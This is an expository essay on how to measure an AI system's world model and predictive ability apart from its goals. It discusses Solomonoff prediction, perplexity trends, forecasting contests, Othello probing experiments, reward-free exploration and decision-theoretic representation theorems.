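Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, worked out in the 1960s how a predictor could start with no knowledge of its subject. His predictor considers every program that a universal computer can run and gives shorter ones more weight, by the same rule that Legg and Hutter's formula applies to environments. As data arrive, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match and predicts the next symbol from the combined weight of the rest. No real computer can complete this calculation, but it gives a standard for comparison.

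Its error bound takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose some set of probabilities μ generates the data, and the shortest program for μ has K bits. The predictor's mixture then includes μ with a weight of about 2^(−K). The probability M(x) that it gives to any sequence *x* is therefore at least 2^(−K) times the true probability μ(x), apart from a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K

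So however long the data run, the predictor's total loss is at most about K bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the true probabilities from the start. If "left, 8 times in 10" takes three bits to describe, the predictor loses at most about three extra bits in total, which over 3,000 trials averages a thousandth of a bit per trial. For yes-or-no data, the expected squared gaps between its probabilities and the true ones add up to at most about 0.35 × K over all trials, so the gaps must shrink towards zero.

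Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer (the "reference machine"), but any such machine can run another's programs using a translator. If the translators between two machines are at most 1,000 bits long, the two versions of the predictor differ by at most 1,000 bits in total on any data. That is at most one bit per prediction over 1,000 predictions, and a thousandth of a bit over a million.

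Scores for reaching goals have no such protection against the choice of reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied Legg–Hutter intelligence, which sums an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. They proved that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible on some reference machine. They also proved that AIXI, the best agent by the standards of its own machine, can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible on another. Both results come from choosing a machine on which one environment has a very short program and so dominates the sum. If that environment rewards only turning left every time, an agent that always turns left outscores one that plans.

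Leike and Hutter also showed that a bad choice of machine can permanently damage the agent itself. An agent may start out convinced that any departure from its routine will end all reward forever. As long as the routine yields reasonable reward, the agent sticks to it and never discovers its mistake. A forecaster that starts with an equally absurd belief can correct it, because it sees the next outcome whatever it predicted.

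These results support a fairly narrow claim that prediction is more objective. Once someone has fixed a sequence of questions, the log score requires neither a utility function nor a reference machine, and universal predictors on different machines make similar predictions given enough data. The contrast with Leike and Hutter's result arises partly from what is averaged. Solomonoff's bound concerns one actual sequence of data, while Legg–Hutter intelligence averages over countless hypothetical environments. An average log score over all those environments would also depend on the reference machine, whereas total reward in one actual environment would not, once someone had defined the reward. Prediction is still more objective in one respect, because defining a reward requires deciding which outcomes are good, while computing a log score only requires observing which outcome occurred.

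### Who chooses the questions?

Someone also has to decide which outcomes to ask about and how much each should count. Suppose two weather services, Northern and Southern, forecast rain and wind. The geometric mean of the probabilities Northern gives to what actually happens is 0.9 on rain questions and 0.5 on wind questions. Southern's is 0.6 on rain and 0.8 on wind. A farmer might put three-quarters of the weight on rain, which ranks Northern first. A sailor might put three-quarters on wind, which ranks Southern first.

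| | Rain score | Wind score | Farmer's average | Sailor's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern | −0.15 | −1.00 | −0.36 | −0.79 |
| Southern | −0.74 | −0.32 | −0.63 | −0.43 |

Northern is the better forecaster for the farmer and Southern is better for the sailor, and neither has made a mistake. Northern scores higher when rain gets more than about 54% of the weight.

Counting every bit equally is still a choice of weights, and often a strange one. In a long court report, the word "guilty" may be one token among thousands, so a model could improve its score far more by learning the court's punctuation habits than by working out who committed the crime.

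The weights therefore reflect someone's interests, but more weakly than a utility function does, because they show which facts matter to that person without showing which outcome the person wants. A wrecker who hopes that ships will run aground cares about the wind as much as the sailor does, and would choose the same weights and the same forecaster. If one forecaster is better on every question, it ranks higher under any weights, so some rankings don't depend on anyone's interests.

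### Training loss as a gauge of progress

AI developers have recently proposed using a prediction score to compare whole generations of models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that companies should share their models' log-perplexity and use it to inform common safety standards. As a first step, Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which describe models after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before any later training.

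According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means the geometric average probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. The evaluation organisation METR analysed the trend, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

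The choice of questions matters here too. OpenAI tested its 13 models on text from its own codebase, which the models had not seen in training. Another company's models, trained on less code, might do badly on that test but well on a test of novels. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ruled out comparing their models by loss on one fixed text because each had been trained on different data. They used question-answering benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results.

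*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) describes how the way a model splits text can also distort the comparison. If one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its loss on that token is 1.39. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the average loss per token is only 0.69. Dividing the total loss by bytes of text, as with the compressed Wikipedia file, removes this problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for GPT-4 and GPT-4o splitting text differently.

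Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same on this measure, although they are almost three years apart. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers.

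*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Nobody measured the finished o3 on the same text, so its later training could not have changed its score. The unchanged score therefore does not establish a dissociation, in which capability rises while predictive power stays the same. During reinforcement learning, o3 may have learned new facts or become better at using what it already knew. To find out, researchers would have to score the systems' predictions before and after that stage.

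### Forecasting contests

Contests on real events do score finished systems. The forecasting website Metaculus runs some of the best known, and AI systems have improved at them very quickly. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that an AI system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup, with AI agents in five of the top ten places. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cautions that luck affects the results a lot, because a season of the Cup has only about fifty questions.

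A separate comparison scores a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too small a lead to distinguish from chance. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus bases its points on differences between log scores. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.25% more. Four of the professionals still beat every bot individually.

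ForecastBench, another contest, has led to a dispute over what its questions measure. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need only a climate database, and that clients bring harder problems with little data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but anyone who picks a set of questions is open to the same objection.

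On some ForecastBench questions, the forecaster sees the current prediction market price and can simply copy it as its own probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters on the leaderboard did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A program that repeats the price would therefore outscore nearly every forecaster on the leaderboard while knowing nothing about the events. Subtracting the price's log score from the forecaster's would fix this, because a copier would then score exactly zero.

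Most contests also leave out conditional questions, which are a large part of what a world model is for. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks whether AI systems can answer such questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The log score applies to an answer only if the condition comes true, because if the Democrats lose, nobody learns what would have happened if they had won.

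### Is a forecaster that searches still only predicting?

Astral Codex Ten describes a modern forecasting agent as a language model that does lengthy research using tools and helper agents. The agent chooses what to look up, which reports to trust and when to stop. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes forecasting as a test of information retrieval as well as world modelling and judgement.

It isn't clear how much the searching helps. One way to find out is to run the same model with different search set-ups. Eleven bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament did this with DeepSeek-R1, and any differences between their scores could have been due to chance. Search may matter more for stronger models or more obscure questions.

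Suppose two agents read the same dossier and each gives a probability of 0.6 to what later happens. They then search on their own. One reaches 0.9, a gain of 0.58 bits, and the other stops after one query at 0.7, a gain of 0.22 bits. The examiner can calculate both gains without assuming what either agent wants, which meets one of the conditions for separate measurement. But the second agent may have stopped because it didn't know where else to look or because it made little effort, and its score is the same in both cases. A contest score for an agent that searches can therefore fall when only the agent's goal-directedness has changed.

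Organisers can reduce the problem by giving every forecaster the same evidence and forbidding further search. They could also let the agents search and then swap their evidence. If the second agent matches the first agent's score of 0.9 after the swap, it can interpret evidence just as well, and its lower original score came from its search.

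## How can one test whether a machine's predictions rest on understanding?

In principle, a machine can predict well without any grasp of how things work. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of replies its makers thought of in advance. A similar table could make forecasts by listing the probabilities of what comes next for every possible history. If those probabilities were right, no forecaster could expect a better log score.

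Nobody could build such a table for anything complicated. Predicting the next result in the maze from the last 30 left-or-right results takes about a billion rows, and using the last 60 takes about a billion billion. So a system much smaller than the table that still predicts well on histories that are new to it must be doing something else. But it may be using rules of thumb that each work only in a limited range of cases.

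Even a table with a row for every possible action would count as a world model, since a system could use it to predict how its surroundings will change. In practice, though, rows may be missing. A system that tracks the state of the world and the laws by which it changes can work out answers to new questions, but one that relies on memorised cases or rules of thumb will fail on some of them, even if its ordinary predictions are just as good. Tests of understanding therefore use questions that the two kinds of system would answer differently.

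### Watching and intervening

Suppose each arm of the maze has a lamp above it, and only the lamp above the food lights up. Two forecasters watch a thousand trials. One concludes that the food switches on the lamp, and the other concludes that the lamp attracts the food. When the left lamp is on, both give a probability of 1 that the food is on the left, and both are always right.

The experimenter then starts switching on the left lamp by hand before every trial. The first forecaster returns to the ordinary probability of 0.8 and averages −0.72 bits. The second still gives a probability of 1 to the food being on the left, and scores minus infinity the first time it is on the right. More observation without intervention would not have revealed the difference, because the two theories imply the same probabilities in that case. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning the available data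 are not enough to determine a hidden quantity.

Zhu makes the same distinction between passive models, which learn regularities from observations, and action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to what an agent does. Chu and colleagues list sensitivity to interventions among four capabilities that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor. In their account, a world model also predicts many steps ahead, respects the constraints of the domain, and can be used by an agent that acts and gets feedback.

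Researchers often judge video generators by how realistic the frames look. But a realistic clip of a glass falling off a table doesn't show whether the generator would predict the outcome correctly if someone put a cushion where the glass would land. An experimenter can test this by having the generator predict what would happen with the cushion, then putting one there and comparing the result. Because the experimenter controls the condition, the forecast can be checked, unlike conditional forecasts whose condition never comes true.

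### Finding a board inside a network

The best-known tests of a network's internals use Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of 20 million games of random legal moves. Each transcript listed only the squares played, so the model was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

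The network might have memorised the games. To check, the researchers removed a quarter of the game tree, all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and trained a new network on the rest. It made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had not been trained on. Different openings can lead to the same position, but a network that is given only lists of moves would have to work out the position to take advantage of this.

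Li and colleagues then used activation probes to look for the state of the board in the network's internal activity. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from that activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. More flexible probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

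A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes also work if they are trained to identify each disc's owner instead of its colour. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Working out a disc's colour from its owner also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't generally combine two facts in this way. Linear probes trained with the labels "mine" and "yours" classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly.

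The finding extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

### Does the network use the board?

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A flexible probe may also compute much of the answer itself. Even with the untrained network, which only scrambles the list of moves, probes got about three-quarters of the squares right.

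Editing the network's activity gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took a partly played game and adjusted the activity until the probe's output for one disc changed to the opposite colour, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the board information that was edited, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board, even though the list of moves it received is the same. Otherwise, its predictions should not change.

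The predictions changed almost exactly as they should if the network uses the board. Across 1,000 cases, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the legal moves on the edited board, counting both wrong and missing moves. After the edit, the average was 0.12. Another 1,000 cases used edited boards that no legal game can reach, so a table compiled from legal games would not include them. In these cases, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

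Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler edit, adding a fixed pattern of activity that stood for "mine" or "yours". This left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the pattern for "empty" erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

But the board explains only part of the network's predictions. In the second half of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves before the stage of its calculation where the probes could read the full board. It may use shortcuts late in the game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms operate at once.

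Probing and editing also require the experimenter to know what to look for. In Othello, the state of the world is 64 squares, and a short program can calculate it from the moves. Nobody has a comparable list for a model trained on a large part of the internet. (Researchers also use probes to look for goals and plans, which raises further problems discussed in the section on goal-directedness.)

### Two routes to the same corner

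Tests on outputs do not require access to the network's internals, but the obvious ones are too easy to pass. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, always makes a legal move until a column fills up. On a board 1,000 rows high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

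Their alternative test compares the continuations a model allows after different histories. If two routes lead to the same street corner, the model should allow the same onward routes after both. If they lead to different corners, it should allow at least one onward route from one corner but not the other, although an examiner may have to look many turns ahead to find it.

The researchers applied this to transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They trained the transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, each giving a starting point, a destination, and then a list of turns such as "east, north". Some routes were the shortest possible, some were the shortest after the researchers randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and some wandered at random. The researchers then tested how well each model could complete a trip when they sometimes replaced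 its chosen turn with a random legal one, like a detour.

| Routes in training | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current corner | Same corner treated as the same | Differences between corners detected | Valid trips with detours at 10% of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

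Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of corners. But when detours replaced just 1% of its turns, its share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%. The probe results in the table do not reveal this weakness, since they show only that the current corner is readable.

The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's directions. Even the map from the model trained on random routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and flew over other streets. Occasional slips alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

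The score for recognising the same corner is strict, though, because a pair of routes fails completely if the model treats even one tested continuation differently. The model trained on random routes failed for half the corners but still completed 97% of its trips when detours replaced half the turns. A world model can therefore be incoherent in places and still be good enough for a demanding task.

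The network trained on random taxi routes may have learned more about the city than the one trained on goal-directed routes because random routes include streets that no sensible driver would use. Othello gave a similar result. By the same tests, a network trained on random games recovered much more of the board than one trained on championship games, and only the first coped with unexpected moves. But the larger size of the random datasets could also explain these results. They had about 40 times as much text for the taxi routes and more than 100 times as many games for Othello. Separating the two explanations would require comparing datasets of equal size.

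Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about who is sitting where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it accepted the same further clues after both, as the sameness test requires, only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is not evidence that current models would fail. The Connect Four example doesn't depend on any particular model, so it is still a good reason not to infer understanding from legal next moves.

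### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but it took Isaac Newton's laws to connect their orbits with falling objects and other forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer would take the same step in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

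The researchers tested for deeper structure by training the model further on a small dataset and looking at how it answered new cases. The dataset's answers depended on the state of the solar system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. A small dataset can be extended to new cases in many ways, but a learner that already relies on the state should give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones. Across 100 such datasets, the model often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with very similar ones.

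The researchers then trained the model to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When they searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. Three of the five did not contain the distance. A comparison model that received the true state recovered the correct law every time.

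The network probably hadn't stored these odd formulas as laws. The search always returns some formula, and the formulas changed from sample to sample, which suggests that no simple law fitted the predictions. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the transformer, which had to infer each planet's mass from positions, while the comparison model received it directly. Positions reveal little about that mass because it has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. But this doesn't explain why the transformer also failed to learn how force depends on distance, since it could calculate distance from the positions.

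The same test gives weaker evidence of understanding in Othello networks than the editing experiments did. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks on new questions about the board, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves was no better at treating equivalent positions alike than one that started from scratch. Networks that had to reconstruct the board often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves, so they had kept enough information about the board to predict moves, the task they were first trained on.

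The two results are compatible because a network can use a board to predict legal moves, as editing shows, without relying on it when it learns something else, which is what further training tests. The further-training test matters more to someone who hopes to use a good predictor for new purposes. In the Othello experiments, networks that did better on this test were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as deciding which player had more discs.

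### Setting the goal after the learning

Another way to test what a system has learned is to let it explore first and give it a goal later. Psychologists used this design with rats long before anyone used it with machines. A rat that has explored a maze without a reward and learned where each arm leads can use that knowledge to find food, water or warmth, whereas a rat that has learned only that turning left is rewarded has no knowledge to use when the goal changes.

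In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is guaranteed to succeed. In the first phase, an agent explores an unknown environment without any reward. In the second, it can no longer explore, and an examiner gives it any reward function, even one chosen to expose gaps in its knowledge. The agent must then find a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the best possible policy.

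Their algorithm first sets an artificial reward for reaching each state and learns policies that reach it. It then collects data by following a random mixture of these policies, and estimates the transition function by counting what happens after each action. When the examiner announces the real reward, a separate planner, which can be any standard one, uses this estimate to calculate a policy.

The maze shows why good estimates work for every goal. Suppose the agent estimates the probability of finding food in each arm to within 0.02. The examiner then assigns rewards between 0 and 1 to the food and the empty dish. Because the two rewards differ by at most 1, the agent's estimate of each arm's value is wrong by at most 0.02. If it picks the arm with the higher estimate, its choice is worth at most 0.04 less than the best one, whether the examiner rewards finding the food or avoiding it.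 Errors add up over longer tasks, so the agent needs to explore more.

Some states are so hard to reach that no policy gets there with more than a tiny probability. The algorithm can ignore them, because knowing nothing about them lowers performance very little under any goal.

Preparing for every goal is expensive. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the amount by which the final policy may fall short. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is

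Known reward: S × A × H² / ε²

Any later reward: at least S² × A × H² / ε²

With 1,000 states, an agent that doesn't know the reward needs about 1,000 times as many episodes as one that does, because it has to learn how likely each action is to lead to each state, rather than only how good the action's results are.

The amount of experience an agent needs depends on how many goals it has to prepare for. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related result for N possible rewards, where the extra factor is roughly the logarithm of N instead of S. For 100 possible goals, the factor is about 5 instead of 1,000. The environment also matters. According to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), the extra difficulty disappears in linear environments, where a set of known features determines how actions lead to new states.

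This design comes closer than the others to measuring knowledge apart from goals. A score based on decisions usually changes with the goal, but here the examiner can average over many goals that the agent could not have prepared for individually. The habitual runner would fail as soon as the goal changed. Someone still has to choose the goals, like the questions in a forecasting contest.

An algorithm that explores without reward still pursues the goal of reaching every state it can, and an agent that explored less persistently would learn less. The agent also has to adopt the announced goal, plan a route to it, and carry out the plan without the small errors that add up over a long task.

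### A benchmark of unfamiliar worlds

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) turned this design into a test for people and language models. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, consists of 43 small grid worlds, including simple versions of plant growth, sandcastle building and the game of Nim. Players can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait, or reset the world for as long as they like, without any reward. They know what type of task will follow, but not the details.

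The player faces three types of task. In the first, the player watches a recording with parts of the picture hidden and chooses the correct final picture from six options. In the second, a rule of the world changes during play, and the player has to say when. In the third, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. The first two are closer to pure tests of prediction, and a forecaster that never pursued anything outside the test could still do well on them.

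People scored 90.2% overall, while o3, the best of the five language models in the main study, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, added in 2026, scored 39.9%, with 44% on hidden pictures, 20% on rule changes and 56% on reaching arrangements. Its result shows that the earlier scores were not close to the highest that language models could reach. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show what the best systems can do now.

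The gap between people and models depends partly on how the researchers calculated it. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results. The researchers chose that percentile because low scores among paid participants often reflect a lack of effort rather than ability. Each model had one attempt, and the researchers did not adjust its score. The comparison therefore corrects for weak goal-directedness in people but not in machines.

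A system's score can be a poor measure of its knowledge, as two simple programs show. One had no knowledge of the rules and pressed keys and clicked at random, yet it reached the target arrangement within 1,000 steps 40% of the time on average. That is more often than o3 or Claude 4 Sonnet did, though they did not necessarily take as many steps. The other program had the exact rules of every world but applied them with basic methods, such as a search that looked at most ten moves ahead, and it did significantly worse than people on all three types of task.

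Poor exploration also lowers scores. On average, people triggered 92.5% of a world's rules at least once before the test, while the original five models triggered between 69% and 83%. People also reset the world and repeated their actions with a small change, as a scientist would. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds.

In one of these worlds, a blue square moves on its own. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, saw the square move, and concluded that the keys controlled it in reverse. Its exploration notes include no check of what happened when it pressed nothing. During the test, it watched a recording in which the square moved without any key presses, which revealed the mistake too late. It had mistaken what followed its actions for what they caused, like the forecaster who thought the lamp attracted the food.

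Examiners could remove some of these influences by giving every system the same record of exploration and asking it to predict what each action would do. They could then pass its predictions to a common planner, as Jin and colleagues did with their estimated transition function. Differences in exploration, planning and execution would no longer affect the results, although a system could still score badly because it made little effort to answer. If a system won't or can't answer questions, an examiner may have to infer its world model from its choices. This is possible under some conditions if the agent is sufficiently capable.

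## Can behaviour reveal what a system believes apart from what it wants?

Animals can't state probabilities, and people and AI systems may have reasons not to state theirs honestly. An observer can watch what they do instead, but every choice depends on both beliefs and values, so a single choice isn't enough to identify either.

Suppose Ana and Ben are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If it stays dry, carrying one costs either of them 10 units of utility. Ana thinks the probability of rain is 0.2, and in rain she would be 40 units better off with the umbrella than without it. Ben thinks the probability is 0.5, and he would be 10 units better off. The expected value of carrying the umbrella is

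Ana: 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0

Ben: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0

Both are indifferent, so an observer can't tell which expects rain and which hates getting wet. Any other probability *p* between 0 and 1 fits the same behaviour if the gain in rain is 10 × (1 − *p*)/*p*. For example, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.01 is indifferent if the gain is 990.

### Using bets to separate belief from value

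The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in 1926 how a larger set of choices could reveal both probabilities and utilities. The observer starts with an event that Ana doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. If she doesn't mind whether she wins a dinner on heads or on tails, she must give each a probability of one half. The observer can then use the coin to measure her utilities, on a scale where winning nothing is worth 0 and the dinner is worth 100. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed lunch and a coin toss for the dinner, the lunch is worth 50, and further tosses divide the scale more finely. The observer then offers her the dinner if it rains. If she values this offer as highly as a guaranteed prize worth 20, her probability of rain is 20/100, or 0.2. Ben would value the same offer at 50.

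Leonard Savage proved a more general result in 1954. He considered acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world, and listed axioms for a person's preferences among them. One axiom requires that someone who would rather bet on rain than on dry weather to win one prize would make the same choice for any other prize. If the person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, they match a ranking of the acts by expected utility, using exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

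Both methods assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. If the dinner is worth more to Ana when it rains, her bets no longer measure her probability of rain.

### When prizes are worth more in the rain

Suppose Ana, a street trader, gives rain a probability of 0.2. She sells nothing on wet days, so a pound is worth four units of utility to her when it rains and one unit when it is dry. A bet that pays a pound if it rains is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units to her, and a bet that pays a pound if it stays dry is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units, so she is indifferent between them. Ben, who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values money equally in all weather, is also indifferent. An observer who assumes that money has a constant value will conclude that Ana's probability is 0.5 too.

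More bets won't correct the mistake if everything Ana can gain or lose in the rain matters four times as much to her as to Ben, as the umbrella does (40 units against 10). Her choices will then match Ben's in every case. Dreze (2015) writes in *Subjective expected utility with state-dependent but action/observation-independent preferences* that "only their products matter to decisions", where "their" refers to the probabilities and the scales of utility in each state.

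Savage's axioms rule out some kinds of state-dependent utility. Someone who likes soup on wet days and ice cream on dry ones might bet on rain when the prize is soup but on dry weather when it is ice cream. This violates the axiom that changing the prize should not change which event a person prefers to bet on. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, showed that dropping this axiom gives a theory in which utility can depend on the state. But Ana makes the same choices as Ben, so she satisfies every axiom. Savage's theorem therefore assigns her a unique probability of 0.5, which is wrong.

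Using a different prize only changes what the observer assumes is constant. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100 yen if the government wins an election and 200 yen if it loses. A trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if the government wins and winning a dollar if it loses. If a dollar has the same value to her in both cases, she gives each result a probability of one half. At these exchange rates, she is also indifferent between 100 yen on a government win and 200 yen on a loss. If a yen has the same value to her in both cases, she must give a government win a probability of two-thirds. In *State-dependent utilities*, first published in 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) showed that Savage's unique probability depends in this way on which outcomes the observer treats as constant.

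They also proved that an observer can find a unique state-dependent utility by asking about hypothetical acts, in which an auxiliary experiment, such as spinning a wheel, determines both the prize and the state of the world. The economist Edi Karni had proved a similar theorem earlier. Suppose Ana imagines that a wheel will decide the weather, with a 0.5 probability of rain. The umbrella is then worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15 to her, so she takes it, while Ben is still indifferent. The observer lowers the wheel's probability of rain until Ana is indifferent too, at 0.2. She is also indifferent about carrying the umbrella in the real weather, so 0.2 must be her real probability of rain.

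This method assumes that people know what they would choose in an imaginary situation and that they replace their own probability with the wheel's. It can't be used with animals, because they can't answer hypothetical questions.

Ana and Ben make the same choices now, but they would respond differently to new information. If both heard a forecast that they trusted completely, giving rain a probability of 0.5, Ana would take her umbrella and Ben would still be indifferent. This counts against the view that beliefs and utilities are only ways of summarising choices, which would imply that Ana and Ben do not differ at all. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft paper, rejects the idea that any two summaries of the same preferences are psychologically equivalent, and applies its account to state-dependent utility.

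### Changing probabilities and utilities together

Savage's method requires acts that attach any prize to any state, including some that make little sense, such as enjoying a dry walk in a downpour. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by having people rank propositions, such as "it will rain", by how much they would like them to be true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this approach.

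In this theory, even a complete ranking of propositions usually leaves the probabilities open. Two people, Cara and Dev, rank the weather:

| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cara's probability | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Cara's value | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dev's probability | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Dev's value | 0.67 | 0 | −2 |

Cara thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and she likes sun as much as she dislikes rain. Dev thinks sun is three times as likely as rain, but he dislikes rain three times as much as he likes sun. They still rank every proposition about the weather in the same order. For example, "it won't be cloudy" is worth 0 to both. "It won't rain" is worth 0.33 to Cara and 0.29 to Dev, and "it won't be sunny" is worth −0.33 to Cara and −0.40 to Dev.

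The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation turns Cara's numbers into Dev's. If P(X) is the probability of a proposition, V(X) is its value, and the average value over all possibilities is 0, the new numbers are

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × V(X))

V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + c × V(X))

Here, c is any number that keeps the brackets positive, and it is one half for Dev. The full transformation also allows changes to the zero and unit of value. The new value V′ rises whenever V does, so the ranking stays the same. The probabilities still add up to 1 because the average of V is 0.

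The ranking does limit the probabilities. Cara's values run from −1 to 1, so c must lie between −1 and 1. Her probability of sun could be anything between 0 and 0.5, but her probability of cloud must be 0.5. If her values had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0 and the probabilities would be unique.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

AI researchers face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to work out a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for this and found that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. Some of these functions explain nothing. For example, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes.

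In the maze with food on the left 80% of the time, turning left is better than turning right by 0.6 × (F − E), where F is the reward for food and E is the reward for an empty dish. An animal that always turns left may therefore prefer food only slightly or very strongly. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the largest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives 1 for food and −1 for an empty dish, but the animal's behaviour doesn't show that its preference is that strong.

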